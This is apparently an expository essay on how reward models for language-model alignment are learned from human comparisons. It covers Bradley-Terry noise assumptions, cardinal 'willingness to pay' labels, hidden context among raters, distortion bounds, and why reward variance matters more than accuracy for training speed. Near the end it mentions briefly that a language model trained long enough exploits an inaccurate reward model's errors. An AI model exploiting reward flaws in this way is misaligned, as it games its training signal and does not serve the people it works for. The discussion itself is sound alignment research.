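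*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind this formula. Each answer is assumed to have a true score, and each person adds her own bias to each score and chooses the answer with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between her two biases has a logistic distribution. A normal distribution gives the formula that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The two distributions have similar shapes, but they turn the same choice frequencies into different score gaps.

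| How often people choose A | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| Ratio of the gaps | 1 : 2 : 4.18 | 1 : 1.90 : 3.45 |

The units differ, so only the ratios are comparable. The third gap is either 4.18 or 3.45 times the first, depending on the shape of the noise, and we can't determine the right shape from the three frequencies. Chains of comparisons could provide evidence. Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. They should then choose A over C 90% of the time if the noise is logistic, and 91% if it is normal. Detecting such a small difference would take thousands of judgements of the same three answers.

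On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous language models, 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In the data for a reward model, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to use people's choices between similar answers to estimate how often they would choose that one. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated gaps between scores approach the true gaps as the data grow, provided that the true scores vary smoothly and the noise is logistic.

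Even accurate frequencies of how often people prefer one answer may not measure how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model rates the two improvements as about equally large.

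### Scores for different prompts

People normally compare answers to the same prompt, so we can add any constant to all the scores for one prompt and they will fit the comparisons equally well. For example, adding 100 to the score of every answer to one medical question leaves the gaps between those answers unchanged. We therefore can't conclude that a poem with a score of 5 is better than medical advice with a score of 3. These constants don't affect training, because the language model has to answer every prompt, so each constant changes the average reward of every policy by the same amount.

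If each prompt's scores could be multiplied by a different number, we couldn't use them to compare improvements across prompts. For example, doubling the scores of all answers to the medical question would make improving those answers count twice as much relative to improving a poem. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out by assuming that the noise in people's judgments has the same spread for every prompt. But people probably disagree more about poems than about arithmetic. If so, the model gives an improvement to a poem a smaller score gap than an equally valuable improvement to an arithmetic answer.

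Sun and colleagues propose that people also compare answers to different prompts. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, these answers tend to differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt, so people label the pairs more reliably. These comparisons would also help determine the constants. But people would be judging which answer is better, not which improvement is larger, so the comparisons don't directly show how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another.

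### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't settle these trade-offs. In their setup, a language model gives each prompt a lottery over answers, and a developer's preferences between models satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. She therefore ranks models by adding up the expected rewards of their answers across all prompts. A training algorithm has to choose from a set of feasible models using only her preferences between pairs of answers to the same prompt. According to the theorem, no algorithm can choose her favourite for every possible set of models and every preference that satisfies the axioms.

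The proof needs only two models and two prompts. One model answers the first prompt better, and the other answers the second prompt better. Two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They produce identical data, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, and it chooses wrongly for one of them. Pareto's proof about shoppers had the same form.

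In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A avoids a dangerous error on a medical question, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better style or spelling on two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but its improvements total 0.4, against 100 for model A.

The theorem matters only if the developer faces trade-offs. If one feasible model gives the best answer to every prompt, comparisons are enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum examined whether trade-offs arise in practice by tracking 100 test comparisons while training a model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall fit improved, but the fit for 27% of the prompts was worse at the end of training than at the start.

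The theorem also assumes that the data contain definite preferences, not how often people prefer each answer, so it doesn't rule out using the Bradley-Terry model to learn how much better one answer is than another. The argument against using the model this way relies on examples like the spelling mistake.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that alignment "needs cardinal human feedback", is stronger than what the theorem proves. The missing information is how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another, and a ranking can supply this if it covers the right options. For example, we could ask the developer whether she would rather correct the medical error or improve the style of both other answers. This is an ordinary comparison between two bundles, much like the housewife's choice between two trades of appliances. With enough such questions, we could find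 the relative sizes of the improvements without asking for a number. Asking about lotteries over answers to a single prompt wouldn't help, because the two developers in the proof agree about those as well.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to compare two answers to a prompt and state the most they would pay to get the better one. Suppes and Winet had proposed this method for household appliances in 1955. Five labellers produced more than 25,000 judgements, using prompts from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Stating an amount reportedly took only about 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better answer. The training then fits the difference between the two answers' rewards to the stated payment. If utility is linear in money and the payments are accurate and cover every pair of answers, this training always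 leads to the feasible model that the developer most prefers.

That condition is stronger than anything Suppes and Winet needed, because an improvement priced at $5 has to be worth exactly five times as much as one priced at $1. The payments were also hypothetical, so the labellers may have exaggerated them. This would be a problem if they exaggerated large amounts more than small ones, but not if they exaggerated every amount by the same factor, since the unit is arbitrary. A labeller reading a stranger's medical question also has to put a price on advice that she doesn't need herself.

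Whitfill and Slocum combined the labellers' answers by dividing each labeller's payments by that labeller's standard deviation. This removes differences in how freely people spend imaginary money, but it assumes that the improvements each labeller saw varied equally in value. The labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

In a first test, models trained on payments predicted new payments with a squared error 55.92% lower than models trained only on choices, so the payments follow a learnable pattern. The result is weak evidence that payments measure utility, because a model trained on payments should predict them better whatever they mean. Squared error also depends on the unit. Whitfill and Slocum gave the payments the same spread as Bradley-Terry rewards before training, but a correlation would have been a cleaner test.

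They also report that the pooled payments don't follow a logistic distribution, and they treat this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model assumes logistic noise around the gap between two particular answers, so payments for thousands of different pairs could have almost any distribution without contradicting it.

A better experiment compared the payments with labellers' overall preferences between models. Labellers considered two language models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better answer to each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments led to the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods gave different results, payments led to the preferred model 92% of the time and choices 33% of the time. Both methods count as right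 if the labeller was indifferent. Some labellers may have made their overall preference match the amounts they had just stated. Still, this is the best evidence that the amounts carry useful information about trade-offs.

Another experiment simulated preferences with an existing reward model, which supplied the exact difference in reward between the two answers in each pair. A language model trained on these differences achieved a 50% higher average reward than one trained only on which answer was better. This shows that accurate differences are useful for training, but the experiment did not test whether people can provide them.

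Finally, Whitfill and Slocum trained full language models on their labellers' data. The table compares the results.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a new pair of answers correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
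| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since training on payments reduced accuracy on style and increased it on substance. But both models ranked new pairs hardly better than chance, and the table has no margins of error. The Arena-Hard result improved by about 55%, but from a very low starting point. The advantage of training on payments also varied with the weight of the penalty. At a tenth of the weight used for the table, the model trained on payments ranked 65% of pairs correctly and the model trained on choices 50%, while at two and a half times the weight both ranked only 34% correctly. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two models scored within half a percentage point of each other.

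In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) infer the strength of people's preferences without asking them to quantify it. They rank each person's comparisons by response time, assuming that quicker answers reflect stronger preferences, and train the reward model to put larger gaps between the rewards in quicker comparisons. Lange proposed a similar ranking of differences in 1934. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. For language models, they used agreement between annotators instead of response times. This raises the spelling-mistake problem again, because people can agree about a trivial difference.

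### When raters want different things

Much of the variation in people's choices, which we have so far treated as noise, may come from people wanting different answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these differences an example of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input.

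They describe a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families, but most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility if the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80% of users choose the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer higher by log 4, or about 1.39. The developer then trains the chatbot to leave the grant out.

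Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against the other answers. Ranking by Borda count is equivalent to the points system used to choose between the park and the library, so which of two answers scores higher can depend on which other answers people compared them with. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under a points system.

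The order of the scores matches the order of average utility if the hidden differences between people affect every answer in the same random way. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover even the order of average utility from comparisons with hidden context. Borda counts tend to give too little weight to extreme utilities. This harms the low-income students, but it may be a useful safeguard if a minority holds extreme and dangerous preferences.

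In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility a method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and that her choices follow her own Bradley-Terry model. The parameter β sets how consistently users choose. If β is 5, a user picks an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 more than 99% of the time.

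Suppose β is 5 and 20% of users give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 80% give A a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, so A wins about half its comparisons, as does every other answer. The comparisons therefore barely distinguish A from the other answers, although A's average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. With many answers to choose from, a developer would almost certainly pick one of the others.

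Using cases like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

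The guarantee is better when users choose less consistently, which corresponds to a small β. The chance that a user picks an answer then rises almost in proportion to how much more she values it, so adding up choices is nearly the same as adding up utilities. When β is large, she picks the answer she prefers nearly every time, whether her preference is moderate or very strong.

Nash learning, which trains towards a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, always achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF does worse. If nothing limits how far the language model may move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most a constant multiple of β². With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

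The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve a popular answer C that the reference model almost never writes. The reward model then scores two other answers, A and B, mainly by how often they beat C. Suppose most users like C best and slightly prefer A to B, but a tiny minority loves B. If B beats C a little more often than A does, B gets the higher score. The limit prevents the language model from writing C often, so it learns to write B rather than A, although A is much better on average. This can happen only if the mix of answers in the comparisons is very different from the mix the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match.

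Chatbot Arena also ranks language models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to the choices of many users, so the same analysis applies. The top-ranked language model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

These are worst cases, and they don't measure how much utility a typical chatbot loses. They also rely on comparisons between people. By averaging utilities, Gölz and colleagues assume that 0.1 units of utility count the same for every user, which is the kind of assumption Robbins regarded as an ethical judgment.

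### When order is enough

A developer doesn't always need to know how much better one answer is than another. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, which means ranking answers in the same order as their true rewards. On this view, any increasing transformation of the true reward would work, and the Bradley-Terry model is one option among several. As an alternative, they propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without using the other answer, and treating the classifier's output as the reward.

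This argument is correct for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Squaring positive scores doesn't change which answer scores highest. Razin and colleagues note that a reward model is always optimal for this purpose if it ranks every pair of answers correctly.

It isn't correct for training with a penalty. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the average reward minus the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

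(probability under the reference model) × e^(reward/λ)

Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B equally often and λ is 1. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the trained model writes A with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. If A's reward is 2 higher, it writes A 88% of the time. Both reward functions rank A above B, but they produce different behaviour.

Since λ is 1, the formula for the trained model is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer that people choose 75% of the time gets a gap of log 3, and the trained model writes it 75% of the time. If λ were 0.5, the model would write it 90% of the time. In this simple case, the size of the gap reflects how often people choose an answer, and training converts it into how often the model gives that answer. The process does not distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a strong preference that everyone shares.

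If the penalty for moving away from the reference model is very small and the model can learn the best answer to each prompt separately, only the order of the rewards matters. Their sizes also matter when improving one answer makes another worse or uses up some of the permitted distance from the reference model.

*GOPO* (2026) takes the ordinal view further. It objects that developers train reward models on rankings but then rely on the sizes of the scores, for example in group normalisation, and it proposes updating the language model from the ranks of the rewards instead. This avoids relying on gaps between scores that may reflect only the assumed noise. But an update still needs numbers, which now come from the ranks. If the ranks are equally spaced, the step from the worst answer to the next counts as much as the step from the second-best to the best. We may have no more reason to believe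 in equal steps than in the reward model's gaps.

### Why a perfect ranking can be a poor teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues show that accuracy can mislead, because training speed also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write any of three answers. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance of the second set is 1,600 times smaller. Training strengthens or weakens an answer according to how far its reward is from the average, so the language model learns very slowly from the second set.

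Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. Training with the inaccurate model is faster because it gives a very high score to a single good answer.

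They tested this by treating an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five new reward models on its choices and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training a language model on each, so the results don't just reflect the choice of unit.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
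|---|---|---|
| Five learned reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| Squeezed copy of the true reward | 0.11 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed copy raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For about the first two passes through the training data, one of the learned models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of them deliberately extreme. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because a language model eventually exploits the errors of an inaccurate reward model, and the true reward can then fall.

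The best reward model also depends on the language model whose answers it scores. A reward model that gives clearly different scores to a weak model's typical answers may give nearly equal scores to everything a stronger model writes.

These experiments show that the order of the scores alone doesn't determine how well training goes. But they don't support reading the gaps between scores as strength of preference, since the true reward had a smaller variance than the rewards from any of the learned models, and training with it was slower at first. A developer might spread the scores out to help the model learn, just as she might add shaping rewards.

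Wrong labels can also distort the gaps between rewards with little effect on accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but accuracy hardly changed. Wu also asked people to compare pieces of text, then secretly swapped their choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If people will accept the opposite of the choice they just made, some of their comparisons may not reflect a stable ranking, let alone a stable strength of preference.
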